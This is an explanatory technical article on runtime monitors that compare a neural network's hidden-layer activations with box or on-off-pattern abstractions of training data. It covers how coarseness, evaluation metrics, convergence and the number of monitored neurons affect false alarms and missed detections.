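# Coarseness of Activation Abstractions and the Curse of Dimensionality in Neural Network Monitors

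## How a monitor compares a network's activations with those seen in training

A runtime monitor is a program that runs alongside another system during use and raises a warning when something looks wrong. One family of monitors for neural networks checks the values produced by the network's internal units, or neurons. After training, engineers run the training data through the network once more and record these values. In operation, the monitor warns when the values for a new input fall outside the record. Two early papers set out the main forms of this approach. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, recorded which neurons were on or off, and Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, recorded the range of each neuron's values. More recently, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches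 for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, attached a range monitor to a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft.

The raw record is of little use by itself, because a new input almost never reproduces the recorded values exactly. The monitor has to generalise by replacing those values with an abstraction, which is a simply described set that contains them and usually many more. The problem of coarseness is how far this set should extend beyond the recorded values. It gets harder as the number of monitored neurons grows, so it is an instance of the curse of dimensionality, a term for difficulties that worsen as data have more coordinates.

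### Why a classifier always names a known class

A neuron multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a learned weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function. This function is usually ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which keeps positive sums and turns the rest into zero. The function's output is the neuron's activation for that input. A layer is a group of neurons that receive the same numbers. The activations of all monitored neurons for one input form its feature vector, v = (v₁, …, v_d), whose length d is the dimension. In the network that Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka trained on handwritten digits, the monitored layer has 40 neurons, so every image becomes a point in a 40-dimensional space.

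The monitors in both early papers use layers close to the output. Henzinger and colleagues justify this choice with the explicit assumption that inputs of the same class produce similar values at these layers and inputs of different classes produce different ones. Detection depends on this separation, because if a novel input (one from outside the classes or conditions of training) produces the same feature vector as an ordinary input, no abstraction of that layer can tell the two apart.

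The last layer of a classifier has one neuron per class, and the network's answer is the class whose neuron has the largest value. Some value is always the largest, so a digit classifier given a picture of a shirt will answer with a digit. Classifiers are normally trained under what *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) calls the closed-world assumption, that test data come from the same distribution as training data.

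The network often fails to assign a low probability to its label for an input like the shirt. In *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) fed 10,000 images of clothing to a digit classifier, which labelled about 4,000 of them as digits with a probability of 0.95 or more. Henzinger and colleagues point out that ordinary training does not require low confidence on novel inputs, so there is little reason to expect it. This is the reason to monitor the hidden layers instead of the output probability.

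### Two monitors, built step by step

Both constructions begin by running the training inputs through the trained network and, for each class c, recording the feature vectors of the inputs that are labelled c and that the network also classifies as c. Leaving out the misclassified inputs is optional, but Henzinger and colleagues found that it let fewer novel inputs through, presumably because a misclassified image stretches the abstraction of one class towards the region of another. Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, build a separate abstraction from the misclassified inputs, and their monitor returns "uncertainty" when a new vector falls inside both this abstraction and the one built from correctly classified inputs.

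A box monitor keeps two numbers per neuron, the smallest and the largest recorded activation:

l_i = min v_i and u_i = max v_i, taken over all recorded vectors of class c.

The box is the set of all vectors with l_i ≤ v_i ≤ u_i for every i from 1 to d. After the network picks a class for a new input, the monitor checks the input's feature vector against the box of that class and warns if any neuron's value is outside its interval. The box takes 2d numbers to store, however large the training set, and a check takes at most 2d comparisons. Henzinger and colleagues usually give a class several boxes, one for each cluster of similar vectors, and accept an input if its feature vector falls in any of them.

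A pattern monitor reduces each activation v_i to one bit, which is 1 if v_i > 0 and 0 otherwise. The d bits form the input's on-off pattern, and the record for class c is the set of distinct patterns. The monitor accepts a new input if its pattern is in the set or, in an enlarged version, if it differs from a stored pattern in only a few positions. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka store the set in a binary decision diagram, a compact graph for sets of bit strings. Checking whether a pattern is in the diagram takes time proportional to the number of neurons, but the diagrams are practical only up to around 200 neurons. Olber, Radlak and colleagues, in *Detection of out-of-distribution samples using binary neuron activation patterns*, store the patterns of each layer and class separately and search for the nearest one.

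A toy network from Henzinger and colleagues shows both monitors at work. Its monitored layer has two neurons, and five training inputs of one class give these vectors:

(0.02, 0.33), (0.04, 0.30), (0, 0.27), (0, 0.30), (0, 0.39)

The first neuron ranges from 0 to 0.04 and the second from 0.27 to 0.39, so the box is [0, 0.04] × [0.27, 0.39]. Two of the vectors have both neurons on and three have only the second on, so the pattern set is {11, 01}. Now suppose that the network assigns three new inputs to this class:

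| New feature vector | Box monitor | Pattern monitor |
|---|---|---|
| (0.03, 0.35) | accepts | 11 is in the set: accepts |
| (0.03, 0) | 0 is below 0.27: warns | 10 is not in the set: warns |
| (0.38, 0.51) | both values are too large: warns | 11 is in the set: accepts |

The vector (0.38, 0.51) comes from a training input of the toy network's other class. The pattern monitor accepts it because 0.38 and 0.02 map to the same bit. Boxes check each neuron separately, so the vector (0.04, 0.39) lies inside the box even though no training input combined those two values.

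### What the construction guarantees

Neither monitor ever flags an input from its own record. A recorded input was classified correctly, so the monitor compares it with the abstraction of its own class, which contains its feature vector by construction. Henzinger and colleagues state this as a proposition, and it needs no assumption about how the data are distributed. A warning therefore proves that the input's feature vector differs from every vector recorded for the predicted class. Cheng and colleagues, in the 2018 paper, call this a "sure guarantee" and argue that it makes a monitor easier to certify than one based on probabilities.

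This guarantee is modest. It does not cover training images that the network misclassified, because they were never recorded. It also implies nothing about a new input inside the abstraction, and a new input outside may be ordinary. Henzinger and colleagues extend the guarantee to every correctly classified input of a known class, provided that the abstraction has "converged", meaning that no further input of a known class would enlarge it. A finite training set cannot establish convergence. To simulate it, they added the test images of the known classes to the record and then ran the monitor on the same images. The false warnings disappeared, as the guarantee implies, so the experiment does not show how many would appear on a fresh set of images.

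The guarantee also doesn't help in choosing an abstraction. Cheng and colleagues illustrate the choice with a drawing of three nested sets around the states visited in training. The innermost set fits the recorded data so closely that almost everything the network encounters in operation counts as "not visited". The outermost is so large that everything counts as "visited", so the monitor never warns. The middle set generalises about as far as it should. All three satisfy the guarantee because they contain the training data.

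A monitor's abstraction can easily be made too fine by accident, so that it flags many inputs the network classifies correctly. For the stop sign in a set of German traffic-sign images, a monitor that stored only the activation patterns seen in training, without enlarging that set, flagged 32.92% of the validation images, while the network's misclassification rate was 3.27%. The network had classified about nine in ten of the flagged images correctly.

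### False alarms, misses and how papers report them

The quality of an abstraction therefore depends on how it handles inputs that are not in the record, which it can get wrong in two ways.

| | Monitor accepts | Monitor warns |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary input of a known class, classified correctly | correct | **false alarm** |
| Novel input | **miss** | correct |

The false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary inputs that trigger a warning, and the miss rate is the share of novel inputs that do not. An input of a known class that the network misclassifies fits neither category, and papers treat it differently. Henzinger and colleagues count a warning on such an input as a detection. Wu and colleagues object that this mixes novelty with error. Dario and colleagues aim to detect only errors, whether or not the input is novel.

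A plain box either accepts an input or warns, so it has only one pair of error rates. Many benchmarks need a graded score. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) obtains one by counting the neurons whose activation lies outside the recorded interval. In the toy example, this exceedance count is 0 for (0.03, 0.35), 1 for (0.03, 0) and 2 for (0.38, 0.51). The monitor warns when the count exceeds a threshold, and each threshold gives its own pair of error rates.

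The most common summary of performance over all thresholds is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen novel input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one, with ties counting half. A value of 50% is no better than chance, and 100% means perfect separation. Swapping the two class labels does not change AUROC if the score is also reversed.

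A monitor can have a high AUROC and still perform poorly. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) tested ODIN, a detector based on output probabilities, on a network trained on photographs of objects, with images of house numbers as the novel inputs. ODIN's AUROC was 89.90%, but with the threshold set for 5% false alarms, it missed 50.92% of the house numbers.

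The other common figure, FPR95, is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%. It causes confusion because, as Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found, papers differ on which class is "positive". Yang and colleagues and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) treat known inputs as positive, so the threshold accepts 95% of known inputs and FPR95 is the miss rate at 5% false alarms. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) treat novel inputs as positive in *OpenOOD v1.5*, the successor to the same benchmark, so FPR95 as defined there is the false-alarm rate at 5% misses. A method can look good on one of these measures and bad on the other.

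*No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) counts known inputs as positive, so it reports the false-alarm rate at 5% misses as FNR95. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark of medical images, counts novel inputs as positive but sets the threshold so that 95% of known inputs pass. Taken literally, this definition would fix the false positive rate at 5% for every method, so the reported figure is presumably the miss rate.

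Error rates from this literature are safe to compare only after converting them to the same denominator. Dario and colleagues give their results as shares of all images. On the uncorrupted test set, the box monitor rejected 4.0% that the network got wrong and 6.6% that it got right, and let through 16.2% that the network got wrong. The network therefore erred on 20.2% of the images. The monitor missed about 80% of those errors and raised false alarms on about 8% of the images that the network got right.

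### The image sets

Most of the experiments use a few public image datasets. Since monitors keep a separate record for each class, the number of training images per class matters as much as the total.

| Image set | Content | Classes | Training / test images | Training images per class (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 10 | 60,000 / 10,000 | 6,000 |
| Fashion-MNIST | articles of clothing | 10 | 60,000 / 10,000 | 6,000 |
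| GTSRB | German traffic signs | 43 | 39,209 / 12,630 | about 910 |
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs of objects and animals | 10 | 50,000 / 10,000 | 5,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | the same kind of photographs, in finer classes | 100 | 50,000 / 10,000 | 500 |

Experimenters get novel inputs in two ways. Henzinger and colleagues train the network on some of the classes in a dataset and hold back the rest, so a network trained on the digits 0 to 4 is then tested on a 7, for example. Wu and colleagues use a different dataset, showing images of clothing to a network trained on digits. Zhang and colleagues classify other datasets as near or far by how closely they resemble the training data. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the photographs in CIFAR-100 are near because they also show specific objects, while MNIST digits, surface textures and scenery are far and generally easier to detect.

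## What it means for one abstraction to be coarser than another

Abstraction A is coarser than abstraction B if A contains every feature vector that B contains and at least one more. A monitor keeps a separate abstraction for each class, so comparing two monitors means checking containment class by class. The ordering comes from program analysis, where box abstractions originated. *Symbolic Methods to Enhance the Precision of Numerical Abstract Domains* gives each family of abstractions a partial order that models their relative precision. The order is partial because many pairs of sets overlap without either containing the other.

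### What inclusion implies for errors

If A is coarser than B, so that B is a subset of A, then on the same inputs the monitor using A has no more false alarms than the monitor using B, and no fewer misses. An input triggers a warning when its feature vector lies outside the abstraction. Any vector outside A is also outside B, so every false alarm of A is also a false alarm of B. If B accepts a novel input, the input's feature vector is in B and therefore in A, so every miss of B is also a miss of A.

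This argument applies to each input separately, so it needs no assumption about how the data are distributed. It does not determine the size of the change, which is zero if no input produces a vector that is in A but outside B. The result holds for all data only if A contains B. If A lacks some vector of B, an ordinary input that produces that vector causes a false alarm with A but not with B.

The pattern sets of Cheng and colleagues (2018) show the effect. They enlarged the recorded set by accepting every pattern within a Hamming distance of 0, then 1, then 2 of a recorded pattern, so each set contains the previous one. On their digit network, the share of correctly classified validation images that triggered a warning fell from about 6.9% to 1.6% to 0.4%, and the share of misclassified images that did so fell from about 69% to 37% to 16%. The misclassified images are not novel inputs,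 but the argument applies to any group of inputs.

In this experiment, the fraction of warnings that were justified rose with each enlargement, from 10.7% to 31.7%, because false alarms disappeared faster than correct warnings. Inclusion does not guarantee this rise, and with other data the fraction could have fallen.

### Which adjustments produce nested sets

Widening every interval of a box by a margin δ, as Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan do, gives a coarser box. Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger (2020), in *Into the Unknown*, get the same effect from a distance. For a cluster with centre c whose box has half-width r_i on axis i, the distance of a vector v is

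max over i of |c_i − v_i| / r_i.

The vectors within distance t form a box with half-widths t·r_i, so raising t widens the box around a fixed centre. Raising the permitted exceedance count also adds vectors without removing any.

The set of inputs that one monitor accepts can contain the set that another accepts, even when the two monitor different neurons and their boxes cannot be nested because they lie in different spaces. Yahiaoui and colleagues define a monitor's accepted region as this set of inputs. Dropping a neuron from a box removes a condition, so the region either grows or stays the same. Cheng and colleagues do the same with patterns by letting unmonitored neurons take any value.

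Increasing the number of clusters does not always make a monitor finer. Splitting a cluster never enlarges the accepted set, because a box around some of the cluster's vectors lies inside the box around all of them. But a clustering algorithm asked for more clusters may regroup the vectors instead of splitting the existing clusters. This can happen with k-means, which Henzinger and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both use. It looks for the grouping with the smallest squared distances to the cluster means. Suppose that one neuron has the recorded activations 0, 4, 6 and 10. The best two clusters are {0, 4} and {6, 10}, which give the intervals [0, 4] and [6, 10]. The best three are {0}, {4, 6} and {10}. The three-cluster monitor accepts a new activation of 5, which lies outside both intervals of the two-cluster monitor. The three-cluster monitor is therefore not finer, even though the total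 length of the accepted intervals has fallen from 8 to 2.

Yahiaoui and colleagues use hierarchical clustering, which starts with many small clusters and merges them two at a time. A grouping with more clusters therefore subdivides any grouping with fewer, so the accepted sets are nested.

### Pairs with no order

A box and a ball around the same data often overlap only partly. Suppose the recorded vectors are (1, 3), (5, 3), (3, 2) and (3, 4). The tight box is [1, 5] × [2, 4], and the smallest disc around them has centre (3, 3) and radius 2. The vector (5, 4) is in the box but outside the disc, since its distance from the centre is √5 ≈ 2.24. The vector (3, 4.5) is in the disc but outside the box. If ordinary inputs produce (3, 4.5) and novel ones produce (5, 4), a monitor that uses the disc classifies both correctly, and one that uses the box misclassifies both. The results are reversed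 if ordinary inputs produce (5, 4) and novel ones produce (3, 4.5).

Two common ways of loosening a box are to add a margin to each recorded interval and to let one neuron fall outside its interval, and they are just as hard to compare. The box with a margin accepts a vector that lies slightly outside the intervals on two neurons, while the monitor that permits one exceedance rejects it. Only the second monitor accepts a vector that lies far outside on a single neuron. Neither is therefore coarser than the other, and an engineer has to test them on data to choose between them.

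Henzinger and colleagues compared boxes with balls and octagons on handwritten digits. An octagon is a box with diagonal constraints on every pair of neurons, so it is never coarser than a box around the same vectors. *Analyzing the Analyzers* (2026) illustrates this by counting the states that each abstraction wrongly includes in a small example from program analysis. The octagon wrongly includes 13 states, and the box includes those 13 and 9 more.

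For a monitor this means that, at a given layer and with the same clusters, octagons detect at least as many novel inputs as boxes and raise at least as many false alarms. Henzinger and colleagues also compared octagons at one layer with boxes at four layers, using a monitor that warned if any of the four boxes was violated. The four-layer monitor detected more novel inputs, raised fewer false alarms, and ran in 2 seconds, while the octagon monitor took 121. By the inclusion argument, this can happen only if neither monitor's accepted set contains the other's. Much of the room for improving a monitor lies in switching between abstractions that aren't nested, because moving along a nested family always trades one error for the other.

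### Volume, number of parameters and probability of acceptance

Volume is the most natural proxy for coarseness. *Quantifying the Precision of Numerical Abstract Domains* proposes it as a measure of precision for boxes, octagons and polyhedra in program analysis. If abstraction A contains abstraction B, then A's volume is at least as large as B's. But A can have a larger volume without containing B, and ranking abstractions by their errors can give the opposite order from ranking them by volume.

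Suppose that a layer has two neurons and that all ordinary inputs give activations between 0.4 and 0.6 on both. Novel inputs give the same range on the first neuron and values between 1.4 and 1.6 on the second. A monitor that flags activations outside the box [0, 1000] × [0, 1], which has an area of 1,000, detects every novel input. A monitor that uses the box [0.4, 0.6] × [0.4, 1.6], which has an area of 0.24, detects none of them. Both boxes contain every ordinary input, so neither monitor raises a false alarm. The first box's extra area doesn't cause missed detections because no inputs fall there.

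If novel feature vectors were spread evenly over a bounded region, an abstraction's miss rate would be the share of the region's volume that it fills. According to *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2020), many classic detection methods implicitly assume this even spread. The assumption fits the outputs of a trained classifier poorly. Henzinger and colleagues trained a network on three classes of clothing and plotted its output probabilities. Images of a fourth class tended to land in the corners and along the edges of the triangle of possible values, as images of the known classes did.

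Volume also depends on arbitrary units. In a ReLU network, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged. The box becomes ten times as wide on that neuron's axis, but the monitor gives the same warnings.

The number of parameters is an even looser guide to coarseness. A box on 40 neurons takes 80 numbers whether it is tight or has a huge margin. Henzinger and colleagues point out that a minimum on the output probability of the predicted class is also a box, with the interval [α, 1] on one axis and no limits on the others. This box has infinite volume and one adjustable number, α, and raising α makes it finer. Adding boxes usually helps exclude unused space, but sometimes it barely helps. Yahiaoui and colleagues tried single linkage, a form of hierarchical clustering that merges the two clusters with the closest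 pair of points. It tends to produce elongated clusters, and the union of the clusters' boxes changed little however many clusters they used.

Unlike volume, the probability of accepting an input depends on where the inputs fall. *Mass Volume Curves and Anomaly Ranking* (2017) distinguishes the two, calling the probability of a set its mass. For ordinary inputs, this probability is one minus the false-alarm rate. *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) points out that infinitely many different sets contain 95% of a distribution. For example, if one neuron's activation is evenly distributed between 0 and 1 on ordinary inputs, the intervals [0, 0.95] and [0.05, 1] both give 5% false alarms, but only the second misses a novel input with activation 0.97. Two monitors with equal false-alarm rates can therefore have any combination of miss rates, so measuring false alarms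 does not show which monitor is better.

### Measuring coverage with a grid

Wu and colleagues wanted a number for how much space clustering removes. They call the box around all recorded vectors of a class the global box and the boxes around its clusters local boxes. Their measure, the clustering coverage, is roughly the share of the global box that the local boxes fill. It takes four steps to compute:

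1. Discard every axis on which the global box has zero width, since a neuron that never varied would make the whole volume zero.
2. Divide each remaining axis into n equal intervals, where n is the number of recorded vectors. With d axes left, this cuts the global box into n^d cells.
3. Count the cells that the local boxes touch, even if only in part.
4. Divide by n^d.

Wu and colleagues call the divided box a "box with a resolution". Every axis is measured relative to the global box, so the ratio does not depend on the neurons' units.

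Their example has five vectors on two neurons: (0.1, 0.5), (0.2, 0.8), (0.1, 1.0), (1.0, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.2). The global box is [0.1, 1.0] × [0.2, 1.0]. Five intervals per axis give 25 cells, each 0.18 wide and 0.16 high. The first three vectors form one cluster, with the box [0.1, 0.2] × [0.5, 1.0]. This box touches 4 cells, in the second to fifth rows of the first column. The other two vectors give the box [0.6, 1.0] × [0.2, 0.3], which touches 3 cells, in the third to fifth columns of the first row. The coverage is 4/25 + 3/25 = 0.28.

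The grid is crude at this size, so coverage overstates how much of the global box the two local boxes fill. The local boxes have a combined area of 0.09 and the global box has an area of 0.72, so they fill 12.5% of it. Coverage is 0.28, more than twice as high, because a cell counts in full if a box touches any part of it. No clustering could bring coverage below 0.2 here, since the five vectors lie in five different cells. Coverage can therefore range from 0.2 to 1, and 0.28 is close to the value for storing each vector separately.

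Local boxes can overlap, and counting the cells in their union exactly takes a lot of computation when there are many neurons, so Wu and colleagues compute two bounds instead. Adding up the coverage of all local boxes gives an upper bound, because it counts shared cells more than once. Subtracting the coverage of every pairwise intersection from this sum gives a lower bound. In the example, the boxes do not overlap, so the bounds are equal. On the output layer of a digit network, the relative difference between them was zero or less than 0.1%.

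The problem with this ratio is that it can shrink exponentially with the number of dimensions, d. Suppose a class has a single local box, half as wide as the global box on every axis. The local box touches about half of the intervals on each axis, and these fractions multiply across axes, so its coverage is about (1/2)^d = 2^−d.

| Neurons (d) | Coverage of a local box half as wide on every axis | Width per axis needed for a coverage of 0.28 |
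|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 53% |
| 10 | 0.001 | 88% |
| 40 | 9 × 10⁻¹³ | 97% |

With 40 neurons, a box that spans half of the recorded range on every neuron covers about one trillionth of the cells, and 1,000 such boxes cover at most a billionth. From coverage alone, a reader would conclude that the abstraction fits the data extremely closely, even though each interval is wide. To reach the 0.28 coverage of the two-neuron example, the box would need to span 97% of the range on every neuron.

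Coverage values from layers of different widths are not comparable. For a single local box in a layer of d neurons, taking the d-th root of the coverage removes the effect of width and gives the geometric mean of the shares covered on the individual axes. For many boxes of different shapes, the root has no such simple meaning.

Within one layer, coverage can still be used as Wu and colleagues intended, to find the clustering settings at which the boxes change. They found that coverage was nearly flat at both ends of the range of settings and varied mainly in between, so they search for this middle interval before testing how detection changes. But coverage is a kind of volume. It measures how much of the global box the clusters leave out, and the novel inputs may be in the part they keep.

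### Overlap between correct and incorrect decisions

Wu and colleagues use another gauge of coarseness, the number of "uncertainty" verdicts their monitor gives. The monitor gives this verdict when a vector lies both in a box built from the network's correct decisions for a class and in one built from its incorrect decisions. A large number of these verdicts could mean that the boxes are too coarse, or that the network mixes the classes at this layer, so that no choice of boxes would separate them well.

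One paper illustrates coarseness with a toy network. Four correct decisions for a class gave the vectors (0.078, 0.062), (0.222, 0.162), (0.69, 0.61) and (0.79, 0.71), and two incorrect decisions gave (0.289, 0.281) and (0.389, 0.381). A single box around the four correct vectors, [0.078, 0.79] × [0.062, 0.71], contains the box around the incorrect ones. Splitting the correct vectors into a lower and an upper pair gives two smaller boxes, neither of which overlaps the box around the incorrect vectors.

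If another incorrect decision had produced (0.74, 0.66), halfway between the two vectors of the upper pair, the box around that pair would contain it. The only way to exclude it would be to give each vector its own box. This would be an example of the network separating correct and incorrect decisions poorly.

One way to tell the causes apart is to use smaller clusters and see whether the overlap disappears. For the digit network it did in most cases, and Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that the network separates the classes well. They caution that if each cluster contains a single vector, every box shrinks to a point and the overlap disappears regardless of how badly the network mixes the classes. A monitor with such boxes would be useless because it would flag nearly every new input. The test is therefore informative only if the overlap disappears while the clusters are still reasonably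 large.

The incorrect boxes are also built from very little data. The digit network classified 99.76% of its 60,000 training images correctly, which leaves about 144 mistakes, or 14 per class on average. A box around 14 vectors may be much smaller than the region where mistakes occur, so a lack of overlap with it is weak evidence of separation. Like the coverage ratio, this gauge uses no novel inputs. It can detect boxes that are too coarse to separate a network's errors from its correct decisions, but boxes that pass may still accept many inputs from unknown classes.

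### Are the warnings of a converged abstraction always genuine?

Henzinger and colleagues claim that a monitor's warnings are "always genuine" once its abstraction has converged, meaning that no further input of a known class would enlarge it. Their proposition is that if the network predicts the correct class, the monitor accepts, and that if the monitor rejects, the input does not belong to the predicted class. These two statements are contrapositives, so only one needs to be checked.

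The claim is true and follows almost directly from the definition. Adding a vector leaves a box unchanged only if the vector is already inside. A converged abstraction of class c therefore contains the feature vector of every possible input that the network correctly assigns to c. When the monitor warns about an input with the predicted class c, the input cannot be one of these, so it is either novel or misclassified, and "genuine" has to cover both cases.

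A converged abstraction can still miss inputs that should trigger a warning. For example, the set of all feature vectors has converged because nothing can enlarge it. A monitor that uses this set never gives a warning, so it raises no false alarms but misses every input it should flag. Any abstraction coarser than a converged one has also converged, so convergence rules out abstractions that are too fine but doesn't limit how coarse they can be.

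Convergence is also a demanding property, because it concerns every possible input of a class, including the rare and badly lit ones. For digital images, a converged box exists in principle. There are finitely many images of a given size, so each neuron has a largest and a smallest activation over all images of a class. But it is hard to know whether these extremes have been found. There are about 10^1888 possible grey-scale images of 28 × 28 pixels with 256 brightness levels, and the few thousand recorded may not include one that would widen the box.

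Testing an abstraction on new data can put an upper bound on its false-alarm rate but cannot show that the rate is zero. Suppose that m new, independently drawn ordinary inputs all fall inside the abstraction. If the true false-alarm rate were p, this would happen with probability (1 − p)^m. Setting this probability to 5% gives p ≈ 3/m, so the false-alarm rate is below about 3/m with 95% confidence. With 1,000 images of a class, the bound is about 0.3%. More images lower the bound, but it holds only if the inputs in operation come from the same distribution as the test images.

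When Henzinger and colleagues simulated convergence, they included the test images in the record, so no unseen images were left for this calculation. Adding the test images often barely affected the detection of novel inputs, so these rarer ordinary images did not stretch the boxes far enough to cause many more misses. For the traffic signs, which had fewer than 1,000 training images per class, they judged that the boxes had not converged sufficiently. They used coarser clusters there and widened the boxes by 10%.

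Their argument also assumes that more training data can only enlarge an abstraction, which is true if the clusters stay the same. If engineers rerun the clustering on the larger dataset, a wide cluster may split in two, and the monitor then rejects vectors it used to accept in the gap between them. This can bring back false alarms even after a box seemed to have stopped growing.

*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) relies on a weaker guarantee that needs no convergence. If the monitor warns about an input, then no training input has a feature vector "close" to that input's. The paper argues against enlarging an abstraction with validation data, because this does not deal with random variation in the inputs. Its method instead computes conservative bounds around the feature vector of each training input and builds the abstraction from those bounds. Lukina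 and colleagues, the three researchers who introduced the idea of convergence, later designed a monitor that keeps adapting during operation. A person labels the inputs it flags, and the monitor can then raise its distance threshold for a class, so the abstraction becomes coarser only after the monitor has given warnings.

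## Why tight boxes reject ordinary inputs as neurons are added

A tight box has no margin around the recorded values, so it flags an ordinary input whenever any monitored neuron's activation falls outside the range recorded for that neuron. How often this happens depends mainly on n, the number of training vectors recorded for the class, and d, the number of monitored neurons. We can derive the rate from ranks without knowing how the activations are distributed.

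### The false-alarm rate

Take one neuron first. Suppose that the n training vectors and the vector of a new ordinary input are exchangeable, which means that every ordering of the n + 1 vectors is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution have this property. The new activation is then as likely as any of the others to be the largest, so it exceeds all n recorded values with probability 1/(n + 1). It falls below all of them with the same probability. If no two activations are equal, the new one lies outside the recorded interval with probability

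2/(n + 1).

With 1,000 training vectors this is about 0.2%, which would hardly bother anyone. But the monitor warns if any neuron is outside its interval, so the small chances add up. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. For d neurons, therefore,

false-alarm rate ≤ 2d/(n + 1),

however the neurons depend on one another. If they are independent, the new vector stays inside all d intervals with probability (1 − 2/(n + 1))^d, and

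false-alarm rate = 1 − ((n − 1)/(n + 1))^d.

For the values of n that matter here, this is very close to 1 − e^(−2d/n), so doubling the number of neurons raises the rejection rate as much as halving the data. The rates below are calculated from these formulas, not measured.

| Training vectors per class (n) | Neurons (d) | Rate if neurons are independent | Upper limit for any dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
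| 6,000 | 40 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 1,000 | 40 | 7.7% | 8.0% |
| 910 | 84 | 16.9% | 18.4% |
| 5,000 | 512 | 18.5% | 20.5% |
| 1,000 | 512 | 64% | none |
| 100 | 512 | over 99.9% | none |

The first row corresponds to handwritten digits and a layer of 40 neurons. The third corresponds to traffic signs, for which Henzinger and colleagues used a network with 84 neurons in its last hidden layer. The calculated rate there is 17%, so it is unsurprising that these boxes needed a margin. The formula would give an even higher rate for their full monitor, because it splits classes into clusters, which leaves fewer vectors per box, and watches several layers, which adds neurons to check. The rows with 512 neurons match the size of the feature vector in ResNet-18, a common image network.

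The upper limit guarantees at most 1% false alarms only when each class has about 200 training vectors per neuron. That is 8,000 vectors per class for 40 neurons and about 102,000 for 512. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, which is too few for the guarantee in either case.

Layers with ReLU have somewhat lower false-alarm rates than the table shows. If a neuron was off for at least one recorded input, its lower limit is zero, and no activation can fall below zero. Only the upper limit can then cause a false alarm, so the neuron's rate drops to at most 1/(n + 1). If this holds for all 512 neurons, the 64% in the table becomes 40%.

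### The rate of one particular box

These rates are averages over the training sets an engineer might have drawn, so a particular box may be better or worse. *Exact Risk-Complexity Laws for Projective Boundaries in Scenario Optimization and Distribution-Free Certification* (Calafiore, 2026) gives a way to bound how much worse, using a different view of the same argument.

Put the new vector in with the n recorded ones, and call a vector extreme if it has the largest or smallest activation on at least one neuron. The new vector falls outside the box around the others exactly when it is extreme among all n + 1. Since any of them could equally well have been the new one,

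false-alarm rate = (expected number of extreme vectors among n + 1) / (n + 1).

With d neurons there are at most 2d extreme vectors, which gives the earlier limit again. Calafiore proves a general law for sets that a few sample points determine in this way, and works through the case of two coordinates with upper limits only. The argument carries over to a box with limits on both sides. When at most 2d points determine the set, the probability that a particular box has a false-alarm rate above ε is no more than

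the probability that a binomial variable with n trials and success probability ε is at most 2d − 1.

For 6,000 vectors and 40 neurons, this puts the rejection rate below about 1.6% for at least 95% of training sets, compared with an average of 1.3%. For 1,000 vectors, that limit is just under 10%. So a box is unlikely to reject ordinary inputs much more often than average, at least when n is well above 2d.

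The counting argument also suggests a way to estimate the false-alarm rate from the training vectors alone, as long as exchangeability holds. An engineer can compute the fraction of training vectors that would each fall outside a box built from all the others. On average, this fraction equals the false-alarm rate of a box built from n − 1 vectors. The count is less informative about the particular box. In Calafiore's example with two independent coordinates, the rate has the same distribution whether one sample holds both maxima or two samples hold one each.

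Learning theory gives the same linear dependence on d. The closure algorithm returns the smallest allowed set that contains every positive example, which is a tight box when the allowed sets are boxes. According to *PAC Learning with Improvements* (2025), the number of examples this algorithm needs grows in proportion to (D + log(1/δ))/ε, where ε is the acceptable error rate, δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it, and D is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a family of shapes is. For boxes in d dimensions, D = 2d. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (Hanneke, 2015) proves the upper bound and compares it with a matching lower bound, which shows that every learning rule has an error of at least this order on some distribution. So when the region to be learned is a box, no learning rule can guarantee better than linear growth for all distributions.

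These general results are of little use for setting a monitor because their constants are large. Hanneke's bound on the average error is 68(D + 1)/n. For 40 neurons and 6,000 vectors, this bound is 92%, while the rank argument gives 1.3%.

### Correlated neurons

Neurons in the same layer are seldom independent. Correlation doesn't change the average exceedance count of 2d/(n + 1), because averages add regardless of dependence. With 512 neurons and 1,000 vectors, an ordinary input has about 1.02 activations outside their intervals on average. If the neurons are independent, 64% of inputs have at least one exceedance. If the neurons tend to reach their extremes on the same inputs, the exceedances are concentrated in fewer inputs and the monitor gives fewer false alarms. For example, if the 512 neurons form 64 independent groups of eight, and the neurons in each group always rise and fall together,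 the box behaves as if it had 64 neurons and the false-alarm rate falls to 12%.

There is good evidence that real layers contain much redundancy. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, studied layers of 128 neurons just before the output, in networks trained on digits and on CIFAR-10. An autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrow middle layer, compressed the 128 activations to 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers and reconstructed them. With 8 numbers, and sometimes with 4, the rest of the original network classified inputs about as accurately from the reconstruction as from the real activations.

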